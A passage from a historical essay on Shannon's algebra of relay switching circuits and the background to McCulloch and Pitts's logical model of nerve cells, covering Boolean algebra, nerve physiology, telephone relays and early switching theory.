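# McCulloch and Pitts's logical neurons and Shannon's switching circuits: the first brain-modelling AI

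## Logic, nerve cells and relays as they were understood in the 1930s

Claude Shannon showed in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938) that circuits of electrical switches obey the same algebra as statements that are either true or false. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed the same for networks of idealised nerve cells in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943).

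Shannon did his work as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to History of Information, he submitted the thesis behind the paper in August 1937. McCulloch was a neuropsychiatrist and Pitts a mathematician. George Boole had published the first version of the algebra in 1847. The relay, the switch Shannon analysed, was a standard part of every telephone exchange, and physiologists had been studying the nerve impulse for decades.

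### Propositions and Boolean algebra

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "it is raining". Propositional logic takes such statements whole and deals only with the ways of joining them. "It is raining AND it is cold" is true when both parts are true. "It is raining OR it is cold" is true when at least one part is, and also when both are. NOT turns a true statement into a false one and a false one into a true one. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a truth table lists every case:

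| X | Y | X AND Y | X OR Y | NOT X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns shows a Boolean function, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of 0s and 1s as inputs. A function of *n* inputs has a table with 2ⁿ rows. The output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 16 functions of two inputs and 256 of three.

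Boole started with classes and came to statements later. In his 1847 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Algebra of Logic Tradition* recounts, XY stood for the things that belong to both X and Y, 1 for everything under discussion, and 1 − X for everything outside X. Picking out the red things twice leaves the same red things, so XX = X. The only ordinary numbers that satisfy this law are 0 and 1, and in 1854 Boole based his whole system on this fact. He wrote that to check an argument, it is enough to test whether it holds under ordinary arithmetic when every symbol is 0 or 1. He gave no proper justification for this rule. For propositions, the rule makes AND multiplication and NOT X equal to 1 − X.

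OR was harder to define, because 1 + 1 is 2 in arithmetic, and 2 is neither true nor false. Boole therefore allowed X + Y only where X and Y had no members in common. In 1863 the logician William Stanley Jevons wrote to him proposing the inclusive OR, with the law X + X = X. Boole rejected the idea and broke off the correspondence. His objection made sense in ordinary algebra, where X + X = X only if X is 0. Later logicians nevertheless adopted Jevons's law, and in modern Boolean algebra + means inclusive OR, so 1 + 1 = 1. NOT X is commonly written X′.

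By the early twentieth century, Boolean algebra no longer depended on what its symbols stood for. Barnett (2013), in *Applications of Boolean Algebra*, counts Edward Huntington's work among the antecedents of Shannon's paper. In 1904 Huntington reduced the algebra to short lists of postulates, and he used the two-element system of 0 and 1 to show that one of these lists was free of contradiction. Anything that satisfies such postulates is a Boolean algebra, even if it has nothing to do with statements.

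Two of its most useful laws bear the name of Augustus De Morgan, who published his own book on logic in the same months of 1847 as Boole:

(XY)′ = X′ + Y′

(X + Y)′ = X′Y′

In words, "it is not both raining and cold" means the same as "it is not raining or it is not cold", and "it is neither raining nor cold" means "it is not raining and it is not cold". Trying the four combinations of 0 and 1 confirms both laws. The laws also make one of the three operations unnecessary, since X + Y equals (X′Y′)′, which expresses OR using only AND and NOT.

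### Writing any truth table as an OR of ANDs

AND, OR and NOT are enough to express every Boolean function, however irregular its table. Suppose that three people vote on a motion, with X, Y and Z equal to 1 for a vote in favour, and that the motion passes if at least two of them support it. Of the eight possible votes, four pass the motion:

| X | Y | Z | Term that is true in this row only |
|---|---|---|---|
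| 0 | 1 | 1 | X′YZ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | XY′Z |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | XYZ′ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | XYZ |

Joining the four terms with OR gives the function:

X′YZ + XY′Z + XYZ′ + XYZ

The method works for any table. Each row whose result is 1 gets a term, which is an AND of all the variables, with NOT on those that are 0 in that row. Each term is true only in its own row, so the OR of the terms is true in exactly the rows whose result is 1. A table whose results are all 0 yields no terms, but it can be written as XX′, which is always false. Logicians call the resulting expression the disjunctive normal form, "disjunction" being their word for OR. McCulloch and Pitts could cite the 1938 edition of David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann's introductory logic textbook for it.

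The normal form is seldom the shortest expression. In the voting example, X′YZ and XYZ differ only in X, so together they amount to YZ. The law that Boole refused, X + X = X, allows XYZ to appear as often as needed, and pairing it with each of the other three terms gives

YZ + XZ + XY

which has six letters in place of twelve. The saving can matter a good deal, because a function of *n* variables may need up to 2ⁿ terms in the normal form.

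By the 1930s many logicians had replaced the algebraic notation with that of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), which writes logic with special connectives and rules of inference. Shannon kept to the algebra, while McCulloch and Pitts used the newer style, so the two papers look far less alike than they are.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's present state determine what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such a machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Unlike a truth table, which has a fixed number of inputs, a Turing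 machine can take an input of any length and use as much tape as it needs. In *(Physio)logical Circuits*, a history of how McCulloch and Pitts came to work together, Abraham (2002) notes conceptual connections between their 1943 paper and Turing's machine.

### Nerve cells

A nerve cell has a cell body, or soma, and a thin fibre, the axon, which carries impulses away from it. The axon ends on other cells at junctions called synapses. In their summary of the physiology of the day, McCulloch and Pitts placed every synapse on the receiving cell's soma. This was already a simplification, since many synapses lie on the dendrites, the branches that spread from the soma.

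An impulse that arrives at an excitatory synapse helps the next cell to fire. The amount of excitation a cell needs to fire is its threshold. According to McCulloch and Pitts, nobody had ever seen excitation through a single synapse set off an impulse. Impulses had to reach several neighbouring synapses within less than a quarter of a millisecond, the period of latent addition. After they arrived, more than half a millisecond passed before the cell sent out its own impulse. This interval is the synaptic delay. Travel time along the axon mattered less. Impulses travelled at under one metre per second in thin axons and over 150 in thick ones, but the thick axons were usually longer, which evened out the arrival times. Just after firing, a cell is refractory, meaning that for a moment no stimulus can make it fire again.

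The link between nerve cells and two-valued logic would depend on the all-or-none law, the finding that a nerve cell sends either a full impulse or none, however strong the stimulus. Edgar Adrian's Nobel Prize lecture of 1932, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, describes how the evidence built up over decades. Around the turn of the century, the physiologist Francis Gotch observed that the electrical wave in a nerve lasted as long after a weak shock as after a strong one. A nerve is a bundle of fibres, and Gotch suggested that each fibre always gave the same response, and that a strong shock produced a larger wave only because it set off more fibres. Keith Lucas, Adrian's teacher at Cambridge, then recorded the contraction of a strip of muscle with only a few fibres. As he increased the stimulus, the contraction grew in sudden steps, and there were never more steps than fibres.

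Lucas's result established the all-or-none law for skeletal muscle but not for nerve. He and Adrian next tried to gauge the nerve impulse by its ability to pass through a stretch of nerve under a narcotic, and found that the strength of the stimulus made no difference. They assumed that an impulse shrinks steadily as it crosses the drugged stretch. The physiologist Kato later exposed the fallacies in this reasoning, and Adrian accepted the criticism. The law was taken seriously long before anyone had good direct evidence for it in nerve. The Nobel Prize biography *Edgar Adrian* records that Trinity College, Cambridge, gave him a fellowship in 1913 for his work on it.

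Better evidence came with the valve amplifier. In the mid-1920s Adrian and Yngve Zotterman cut down a small frog muscle until it held a single sense organ, stretched it, and recorded the impulses in the one nerve fibre leading from it. In recordings of this kind, the impulses kept the same size and duration however far the muscle was stretched, but their frequency rose from about 10 a second to 50 or more as it lengthened. So the all-or-none law holds for the single impulse, and the nerve conveys the strength of a stimulus through the frequency of impulses and the number of active fibres. Adrian also suspected that slower, longer-lasting electrical changes in the cell gave rise to the impulses. Treating a nerve cell as either firing or not firing at a given moment is therefore well supported for the impulse, but it leaves out the frequency of impulses and these slower changes.

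Some impulses inhibit the next cell. Charles Sherrington, who shared the 1932 Nobel Prize with Adrian, found no sign that these impulses differ in kind from the ones that excite. The effect depends on where the impulses arrive. One fibre can probably excite one target and inhibit another, but its effect on each target stays the same.

In *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, Sherrington (1932) measured inhibition by how much it reduced a reflex twitch of constant size. A single shock to a nerve in an animal's leg sent one volley of impulses to the spinal cord, which made a muscle in the leg twitch. Each motor nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls respond all-or-none, so the tension of the twitch showed how many of these cells had fired. An inhibitory volley just before the shock made the twitch smaller. Two such volleys reduced it further, even when the second was weaker and could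 reach only cells that the first had reached. The two together must therefore have stopped some cells that neither could stop alone. An excitatory volley between the inhibition and the test shock cancelled part of the inhibition. Sherrington concluded that excitation and inhibition add together at the individual cell, as positive and negative quantities.

He inferred this from the tension of whole muscles, without recording from any single motor cell, and his explanation of how inhibition works was tentative. According to McCulloch and Pitts, experiments had still not shown by 1943 whether an inhibitory impulse blocks a cell outright or only makes it harder to excite.

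### Relays

A relay is a switch that an electric current operates. A coil of wire surrounds an iron core. When current flows through the coil, the core becomes a magnet and attracts a movable piece of iron called the armature. The armature pushes a set of thin metal springs, making the contacts on them touch or separate. When the current stops, the armature and springs return to their resting positions. A make contact closes when current flows through the coil, and a break contact opens. The contacts are in separate circuits from the coil, so the contacts of one relay can switch the current to the coil of the next.

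Wagar (1938), in *The U-Type Relay*, described a new relay from Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the main American telephone company. A single coil could close as many as twelve make contacts at once, and the factory could fit make and break contacts in several hundred combinations.

Two contacts in series, one after the other along the same wire, let current through only if both are closed. Two contacts in parallel, on branches that split and rejoin, let it through if at least one is closed. The new relay used parallel contacts to protect against dust. Each movable spring had a forked end with a contact on each prong, so if dirt held one contact open, the other could still close. The second contact was no help if the first stuck shut. Wagar calculated that if a single contact fails once in ten thousand operations, a pair fails once in a hundred million. The pair's failure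 rate is the square of the single contact's only if the two contacts fail independently, which the fork was meant to ensure.

Telephone companies needed many relays because each call required many small operations before anyone could speak. In a manual exchange, an operator did much of this work by asking for the number, testing the line and plugging in a cord. Even so, *Relays in the Bell System* (1924) reports that a manually connected call in a large city used about 21 relays. With automatic switching the number could reach 146, and some long-distance calls used more than 300. The Bell System completed about 42 million calls a day, with over 1.5 billion contact closures, or about 36 per call.

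Automatic exchanges then spread quickly. *Crossbar Dial Telephone Switching System* (1939) reports that since 1921 the company had installed 456 offices of one automatic type, the panel system, for nearly 4.5 million telephones in 26 cities, or roughly 10,000 telephones per office. *Economics of Telephone Relay Applications* (1954) gives a later figure of more than 60,000 relays in a typical large office, with about 1,000 involved in each dialled call in a large city.

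The crossbar exchanges that opened in New York in 1938 routed calls using a central control unit, the marker, made almost entirely of relays. The first digits of a dialled number operated one particular relay in the marker, which fixed the route to the office the caller wanted. The marker then tested the lines to that office for a free one, looked for three free stretches of internal wiring that joined end to end, closed the switches along them, and checked the connection for faults. If every line on the usual route was busy, it tried another route. The sequence took about half a second, and many of the relays had to operate and release in the right order for the call to go through.

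## Shannon's algebra of switching circuits, 1937–1938

In the 1930s, engineers designed relay circuits like those of the crossbar marker largely by trial and error. As Shannon described it in his thesis, an engineer built a circuit that met one requirement and kept adding to it until it met them all. This took a long time and seldom produced the simplest circuit. The result often contained "sneak circuits", unintended paths for current. Working out what an existing circuit did was also laborious, since the engineer had to trace what happened from every starting position of the switches. Shannon wanted to use algebra both to design circuits, which he called synthesis, and to work out their behaviour, which he called analysis.

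Shannon came to switching circuits through Vannevar Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer for solving differential equations, which he helped to maintain at MIT. In a 1987 recollection quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Shannon, Claude Elwood*, he said that the main machine worked with spinning disks and integrators, but a complicated relay circuit controlled it, and he had to understand both. He knew symbolic logic from a course at the University of Michigan, realised that Boolean algebra suited relay circuits, and went to the library for books on the algebra.

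The thesis is dated 10 August 1937, although its title page gives 1940 as the year of the degree. Frank Hitchcock, an MIT mathematician, supervised it. According to Barnett, Bush was impressed enough to sponsor its publication. The shortened version that became the 1938 paper was presented to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in Washington that June.

### Hindrance

Shannon considered only circuits made of switches and relay contacts. Such a circuit either conducts between any two terminals or does not. He gave each pair of terminals a variable called the hindrance. It is 0 when the circuit between them is closed, so that current can pass, and 1 when the circuit is open. The hindrance can change over time, but it is always 0 or 1.

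He then defined X + Y as the hindrance of two circuits in series and XY as the hindrance of the same two in parallel. His postulates describe how switches behave:

| Postulate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 · 0 = 0 | closed in parallel with closed is closed |
| 1 + 1 = 1 | open in series with open is open |
| 1 + 0 = 0 + 1 = 1 | open in series with closed is open |
| 0 · 1 = 1 · 0 = 0 | closed in parallel with open is closed |
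| 0 + 0 = 0 | closed in series with closed is closed |
| 1 · 1 = 1 | open in parallel with open is open |
| X = 0 or X = 1 | at any moment a circuit is either closed or open |

All the postulates except the last come in pairs. Swapping 0 with 1 and addition with multiplication turns one member of a pair into the other, so every theorem has a dual that needs no separate proof. Only the postulate 1 + 1 = 1 differs from ordinary arithmetic, and it is a case of the law X + X = X, which Boole had refused to accept. Each variable has only two values, so trying every combination is enough to prove a theorem.

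Shannon represented negation with the two kinds of contact on a relay. He used X for the hindrance of the make contacts, which close when the relay operates, so X = 0 for a relay that has operated. The hindrance of the break contacts, which open when the relay operates, is X′, so X′ is 1 when X is 0 and 0 when X is 1. A make contact and a break contact of the same relay never conduct in series (X + X′ = 1) and always conduct in parallel (XX′ = 0). These equations assume that a relay acts instantly and that all its contacts move together. Real contacts do not move exactly together, and Shannon left the designer to choose contacts with the right order of movement once the algebra was finished.

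He set out the match between circuits and propositional logic in a table:

| Symbol | In a circuit | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| X | the circuit X | the proposition X |
| 0 | the circuit is closed | the proposition is false |
| 1 | the circuit is open | the proposition is true |
| X + Y | X and Y in series | X or Y is true |
| XY | X and Y in parallel | X and Y are both true |
| X′ | a circuit that is open when X is closed, and closed when X is open | the contradictory of X |
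| = | the circuits open and close together | each proposition implies the other |

In this table 0 means "conducts" and corresponds to "false", so X can be read as the statement "this circuit is open". Two circuits in series are open if either is open, so series connection is OR. Two in parallel are open only if both are, so parallel connection is AND. Later engineers usually wrote 1 for a closed circuit, which made series connection AND and parallel connection OR. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the Engineer's Mind-Set to Boolean*, credits the reversal to a 1949 book by the physicist Douglas Hartree.

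Shannon knew that either convention would give the same theorems, by duality. He found sums easier to manipulate than products, and one of his methods for sharing contacts between relays worked only on sums. Hindrance also behaved much like impedance, electrical engineers' everyday measure of a circuit's opposition to alternating current.

Shannon used postulates for symbolic logic that Huntington had published in 1933 to prove that the two systems are the same, which a table of matching entries cannot do by itself. If 0 and 1 are the only elements, Huntington's postulates follow from Shannon's. Conversely, Huntington's postulates imply all of Shannon's except the requirement that a variable be 0 or 1, which propositional logic adds. Any theorem of propositional logic is therefore also a theorem about relay circuits, so Shannon could take De Morgan's laws directly from logic books.

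### Saving contacts

One of his theorems has no counterpart in school algebra:

(X + Y)(X + Z) = X + YZ

The left side describes two parallel branches, one with contacts X and Y in series and the other with X and Z in series. The right side describes a single X contact followed by Y and Z in parallel. If X = 0, both sides reduce to YZ, and if X = 1, both are 1. The two circuits therefore conduct in the same cases, but the right-hand one needs three contacts instead of four. For ordinary numbers the equation is generally false. If all three variables are 1, for example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

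The savings can be much larger. Shannon took a circuit with thirteen contacts:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

The first contact, W, is in series with everything else. If W is open, no current passes, whatever the other contacts do. The rest of the circuit therefore matters only when W = 0, and W′ can be replaced there by 1. The factor (S + W′ + Z) becomes 1 and drops out, leaving

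W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

Now X and Y are also in series with the rest, so both can be set to 0 inside the brackets. This gives Z(Z′ + S′V), which equals ZS′V because ZZ′ = 0. The final circuit, W + X + Y + ZS′V, has six contacts.

The algebra also yields the wiring of a lamp with a switch at each end of a staircase. Moving either switch should turn the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. Let X and Y be the positions of the switches, and let the lamp be lit when they agree:

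| X | Y | Hindrance | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | on |

The hindrance (X + Y)(X′ + Y′) fits the table. One branch conducts when both switches are at 0 and the other when both are at 1. In practice, each switch has an arm that touches one of two contacts, and two wires run between the switches. Each additional switch goes between these two and either passes the wires straight through or crosses them. A circuit with *n* switches needs 4(*n* − 1) contacts. Shannon acknowledged that electricians already knew this circuit.

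He also compared it with the best series-parallel circuit for the same job, one built entirely from series and parallel connections. He stated that this would need 3 · 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 contacts, and that no other function of *n* variables needed more. The formula is a correct upper limit, but the lamp circuit does not need that many contacts. For four switches the formula gives 22, while 16 are enough if the designer compares the switches in pairs and then compares the two results. Each pair's comparison takes four contacts, as does its negative, and the final step uses each of these four small circuits once. Shannon's proof considered only circuits that split off one switch at a time.

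### A circuit for every Boolean function

Shannon arrived at the normal form, the OR of ANDs, one variable at a time, through an expansion that he compared to the Taylor series of calculus. One of its two forms is

f(X, Y, Z, …) = [X + f(0, Y, Z, …)] [X′ + f(1, Y, Z, …)]

Here f(0, Y, Z, …) is what remains of the function when X is 0. The equation describes two parallel branches. One connects a make contact of relay X to a smaller circuit for when X has operated, and the other connects a break contact to a smaller circuit for when it has not. Expanding the smaller circuits in the same way until no variables remain gives a circuit for any Boolean function. The other form, which swaps series and parallel, leads to the OR of ANDs.

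The expansion is also useful when a relay has few contacts to spare. For any function, a designer can limit one chosen relay to two contacts, one make and one break. A second relay then needs at most four.

For the three-person vote, the earlier expression YZ + XZ + XY had six letters. Setting X to 0 leaves YZ, and setting it to 1 leaves Y + Z, so the expansion gives (X + YZ)(X′ + Y + Z). The X′ is unnecessary because when X is 0, the first bracket decides the result. Dropping it leaves (X + YZ)(Y + Z), which has five letters and therefore needs five contacts.

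Each letter stands for one contact only in a series-parallel circuit. In a bridge, two paths run side by side between the terminals, one through contacts R and S and the other through U and V, and a fifth contact, T, joins their midpoints. Current can also take the routes R–T–V and U–T–S. The circuit conducts if any of the four routes has zero hindrance, so its hindrance is the product

(R + S)(U + V)(R + T + V)(U + T + S)

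Shannon reduced this to R(U + TV) + S(V + TU), which has eight letters, although the bridge has only five contacts. His algebra could show what a given bridge did, but a designer who started from what the circuit had to do and looked for the shortest expression would miss the bridge and build something larger.

### The design method

In Shannon's design procedure, the designer first assigned variables to the switches and relays named in the requirement, then added one for each extra phase of operation and each time delay. The designer next wrote an equation for every relay that the circuit controlled, simplified the equations, and drew the circuit, making any changes required by practical matters such as heavy currents.

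Turning words into equations took some care. A relay operates when the circuit feeding its coil has hindrance 0, and a sum is 0 only if all its terms are. In a description of when a relay should operate, + therefore means "and", while multiplication means "or". Suppose that relay U is to operate if x has operated, and y or z has operated, and at least one of v, w and z has not. The equation is

U = x + yz + v′w′z′

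Some relays also have to stay on after the signal that started them has ended. Shannon described such a relay with the equation

X = RX + S

One of the relay's own make contacts is in parallel with the starting contact R, and both are in series with S. Once R closes and the relay operates, the relay's own contact keeps the current flowing until S opens. While R is open and S is closed, the equation reduces to X = X, which is true whether X is 0 or 1. The relay's state then depends on what happened before, so the designer also has to know the starting conditions and the order of events.

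Shannon's electric combination lock opened only if the user pressed button c, then b, then a and c together, then d. A wrong button set off an alarm. He used one relay for each step of the sequence. Because nobody can press two buttons at exactly the same time, he added a relay with a time delay, so that holding down a or c alone at the third step set off the alarm only if it went on too long.

Shannon also had a method that used fewer contacts for symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many of the variables are 0. The current enters at the bottom of a ladder of wires. Each relay that has operated moves it up one level, and each relay that has not leaves it where it is. The final level gives the number of operated relays, so the designer connects the output to the levels for which the circuit should conduct. In one example, a relay had to operate when exactly one, three or all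 four of a group of four relays had operated. Ordinary simplification gave a circuit with 20 contacts, the ladder gave 15, and a further step using duality gave 14. In the thesis, he used the same idea for a vote counter with twelve switches and thirteen lights, numbered 0 to 12, in which the light for the number of "yes" votes came on.

His binary adder applied the method to arithmetic. In binary notation each digit is 0 or 1 and the columns stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Switches hold the digits of the two numbers, and relays hold the digits of the sum and the carries. A digit of 0 corresponds to hindrance 0, and a digit of 1 to hindrance 1. In the rightmost column, with digits a and b,

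sum digit = ab′ + a′b

carry = ab

The sum digit is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, which is the function from the staircase lamp. Every other column also receives a carry, c, from the column to its right. There the sum digit is 1 if one or all three of a, b and c are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The rule for the carry is the same as for the three-person vote. Adding 6 (110) and 3 (011) works as follows:

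| Column | a | b | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the digit for 8, and the result is 1001, or 9. Both functions are symmetric, so Shannon built them as ladders. Adding longer numbers only requires more copies of the same circuit.

Shannon concluded that relays could automatically carry out any operation that someone could describe completely in a finite number of steps, using words such as "if", "or" and "and". He did not prove this or define a step exactly, and neither the thesis nor the paper lists Turing's 1936 paper in its references.

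The thesis ended with a design for a larger machine, which Shannon left out of the 1938 paper. It would print the smallest factor of every whole number up to 100 million and mark the primes. A mathematician named Kulik had spent 20 years on such a table, but it contained so many errors that nobody published it. Shannon planned to use about a thousand mechanical counters, one for each prime below 10,000, controlled by relays. He estimated that the machine could handle five numbers a second and finish in about two months. In the thesis, but not the paper, Shannon also remarked that the analogy works in the opposite direction and that electric circuits can represent logical relations. He wrote that this had led to interesting results, but that they were not important to the thesis.

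### Earlier work in other countries

Several people had connected logic with switches before Shannon, although he later explained his discovery by saying that "no one else was familiar with both fields at the same time", according to University College Cork.

In 1886 the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce wrote to his former student Allan Marquand, who had built a mechanical logic machine, and recommended electricity for such devices. He drew a series circuit, which conducted only if all its keys were closed, and a parallel circuit, which conducted if any one was. He compared them to logical multiplication and addition respectively, the convention that Hartree would suggest in 1949. But he gave no method for designing or simplifying circuits, and the idea stayed in a private letter.

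The physicist Paul Ehrenfest came closer to Shannon's question in 1910, when he reviewed a Russian translation of Louis Couturat's *The Algebra of Logic* and asked whether the same algebra could be applied to the wiring of an automatic telephone exchange. An engineer would want to know whether the exchange worked for every combination of switch positions and whether it had unnecessary parts. Ehrenfest stated the problem but did not work out the algebra to solve it. Shannon's references include the English translation of Couturat's book, but not Ehrenfest's review.

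In Japan, Akira Nakashima of the electrical company NEC developed an algebra and published it before Shannon. According to Yamada's *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan* (2004), Nakashima began a series of papers on relay circuits in 1934, and in September 1935 he gave a talk in Tokyo on a theory for designing them that included De Morgan's theorem. In 1936 he and his colleague Masao Hanzawa formulated an algebraic design method.

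Nakashima started from existing relay circuits and looked for the principles behind them. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Switching Theory/Relay Circuit Network Theory/Theory of Logical Mathematics* explains that he treated each contact as an impedance that was either zero or infinite. Impedances in series add up, and infinity plus infinity is infinity, so Shannon's odd-looking rule 1 + 1 = 1 follows naturally. According to the museum, Nakashima realised only several years later that his algebra was Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic, and until then he had to work out its rules for himself. NEC moved him to transmission engineering in 1936, soon after he had begun this work, and he could continue it only at home at night.

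Shannon's 1938 paper did not cite Nakashima, contrary to some accounts. Its four references are a bibliography of symbolic logic, books by Couturat and Whitehead, and an article by Huntington. Shannon seems to have found the algebra independently, but Nakashima and Hanzawa published such an algebra first.

Victor Shestakov, in the Soviet Union, worked out both the algebra and its connection with logic. BBVA OpenMind dates his theory to 1935, although it appeared in print only in 1941, in Russian. The 1935 date rests on the later testimony of Soviet mathematicians. *Switching circuit* lists his 1938 thesis at Moscow's Lomonosov State University, on constructing and simplifying two-terminal circuits, which provides a firmer date. Shestakov may therefore have had the idea before Shannon, but hardly anyone outside Moscow could have learned of it before 1941. The subject later grew in the Soviet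 Union, and *Early Work in Switching Theory and Logic Design in USSR* (Stanković, Astola and colleagues, 2016) devotes a chapter to the school of the engineer Mikhail Gavrilov.

Shannon's own contribution was to bring the parts together in one accessible English paper. He identified the algebra with propositional logic at the start, which gave him many existing theorems, and he used them to work through complete designs.

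### How quickly engineers took it up

History of Information repeats the claim that Shannon's thesis was the most significant master's thesis of the twentieth century. University College Cork states that his ideas "were applied rapidly". Herman Goldstine, who helped develop early electronic computers, wrote in 1972 that the paper helped turn digital circuit design from an art into a science.

Bullynck tested this picture against American papers, technical reports and patents from 1938 to 1958, mostly from Bell Labs, MIT and Harvard. He found that engineers did not adopt the algebra immediately. They could use it in only a few situations, and even then they had to combine it with other techniques and their own practical knowledge. In an earlier draft, *The engineer's "peculiar sort of frustration" with Shannon's Boolean algebra*, he estimated that making it practical took about a decade.

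In Shannon's method, a short expression does not always give the circuit with the fewest contacts, as the bridge shows. Telephone exchanges depended heavily on the order in which relays operated, and Shannon had worked examples of this but no general theory. He listed useful theorems for simplifying expressions but gave no procedure for choosing among them, and he admitted that the result depended somewhat on the designer's ingenuity. An experienced engineer could therefore reasonably doubt that the algebra would save any work.

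Shannon's second major paper on switching circuits also reached engineers late. He had its main results in 1940 but did not publish it until 1949. At Bell Labs, George Stibitz and Samuel Williams built relay calculators from reusable basic units, but according to Bullynck they never published on that approach.

Better methods arrived in the 1950s. William Keister and two colleagues published a textbook, *The Design of Switching Circuits*, in 1951. The philosopher Willard Quine wrote about simplifying Boolean functions in 1952, and Maurice Karnaugh introduced a diagram for doing so in 1953. A Karnaugh map is a truth table rearranged as a grid so that neighbouring squares differ in only one variable. When two neighbouring squares both contain a 1, a single, shorter term can replace their two terms. In the three-person vote, for example, X′YZ and XYZ become YZ. The designer can see such pairs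 at a glance. According to Wolfram Science, the map remained the most common method in practice until well into the 1980s.

George Mealy (1955) and Edward Moore (1956) published work on sequential circuits, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as present ones. Samuel Caldwell, one of the MIT teachers Shannon had thanked in 1938, published a textbook on switching circuits and logical design in 1958.

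In 1951 Howard Aiken's computing laboratory at Harvard published a theory of switching that used ordinary arithmetic instead of Shannon's algebra. Stanković and colleagues treat it as a separate approach. OR becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when x and y are both 1 and so avoids the rule 1 + 1 = 1.

Bullynck concludes that the algebra became more generally useful once engineers had created standard situations in which to apply it. Electronic computers offered many of these. Their designers could combine logic gates, small circuits that each compute one simple Boolean function such as AND, without reconsidering the electrical details each time. A Boolean expression then corresponded much more directly to the physical components than it had in a relay exchange.

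He did not use engineers' notebooks, and he postponed studying IBM and the West Coast, so some designers may have used the algebra before anything appeared in print. Even so, the dates of the textbooks and simplification methods fit gradual adoption much better than an immediate revolution.

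## How McCulloch and Pitts came to describe nerve cells in logic, 1923–1942

McCulloch came to logic from philosophy, whereas Shannon came to it from a relay circuit he had to understand. When a teacher at Haverford College asked McCulloch in 1917 what he meant to do with his life, he answered that he wanted to find out what a number is, and what sort of thing a man is if he can know one. He thought mathematicians had settled the first question. According to Abraham, the second led him to study philosophy and psychology at Yale, take a master's degree in psychology at Columbia in 1923, and graduate from Columbia's medical school in 1927.

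### The psychon

From 1920 McCulloch tried to construct a logic for verbs of action and perception. He gave up in 1923 and turned to the logic of propositions. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, he traced the change to conversations that February with the geneticist T. H. Morgan. Morgan was uneasy that a gene had to be both a physical thing at one place on a chromosome and a determinant of the properties of a whole population. McCulloch saw the gene as a smallest possible message, which could be present in many places and have different effects in each.

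Perception seemed to need something similar. Suppose a person can tell two weights apart only if they differ by at least 2 per cent, and each box in a row is 1 per cent heavier than the one before. The person cannot tell neighbouring boxes apart but can tell a box from the one two places along. McCulloch concluded that even the 1 per cent steps must produce signals, and that the person notices a difference when the signals add up.

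McCulloch called his smallest mental event a psychon. In 1961 he described it as an event that either happened or did not, and that happened only if its particular cause had happened. Its occurrence therefore implied its cause, and it passed this implication on to later psychons. Psychons could also combine into the equivalent of more complicated propositions about their causes. If one psychon occurs only after a flash and another only after a bang, a third that occurs only after both of these psychons amounts to the statement "there was a flash and a bang".

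Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that the only records of this early work are a few passages in McCulloch's later essays. McCulloch did mention the psychon in a letter of February 1943, and in their paper of that year he and Pitts wrote that one of them had "many years ago" come to treat a neuron's response as a proposition. The idea is therefore older than the paper, but its date and origin depend on McCulloch's memory. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, connects psychons with the monads of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the indivisible units of perception in his philosophy. But McCulloch remembered studying Leibniz's book on monads at Yale in the 1930s, which would be too late to have given him the idea.

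Around 1929, by his own account, McCulloch realised that the all-or-none impulse of a nerve cell behaved like a psychon. Excitation and inhibition between cells would then perform the logical operations. This required that a cell fire only when something caused it to, since an impulse without a cause would amount to a false statement. McCulloch later noted that nobody at the time knew of spontaneous activity in nerve cells.

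### Impulses that travel in a loop

By then McCulloch was also thinking about loops. Many of his patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York, where he worked from 1927 to 1929, had the tremor of Parkinsonism. Impulses from the spinal cord make a muscle contract, and the contraction sends impulses back to the cord, which may set off the next contraction. McCulloch and a fellow intern, Samuel Wortis, could not decide whether the tremor came from this loop or from a rhythmic signal originating in the central nervous system. They also wondered whether epilepsy came from a loop within the brain.

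Both men considered such loops a fault. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had suggested that loops existed in the central nervous system, but nobody had produced convincing pictures of one. In July 1930 the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie published what Piccinini calls the first theoretical paper to propose them, and Kubie used them to explain memory. McCulloch did not see the paper at the time. Some years later the physiologist Alexander Forbes told McCulloch that he believed in chains of cells that delay an impulse, but not in chains that keep it circulating.

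Loops also caused trouble in McCulloch's theory. While teaching physiological psychology at a college in Brooklyn between 1929 and 1931, he found that his scheme worked well as long as activity passed from one rank of neurons to the next. But if neuron A excites neuron B and B excites A, an impulse in A implies an earlier one in B, which implies an earlier one in A. The impulse in A then seems to be among its own causes. McCulloch thought this was absurd, because "one cannot be one's own ancestor".

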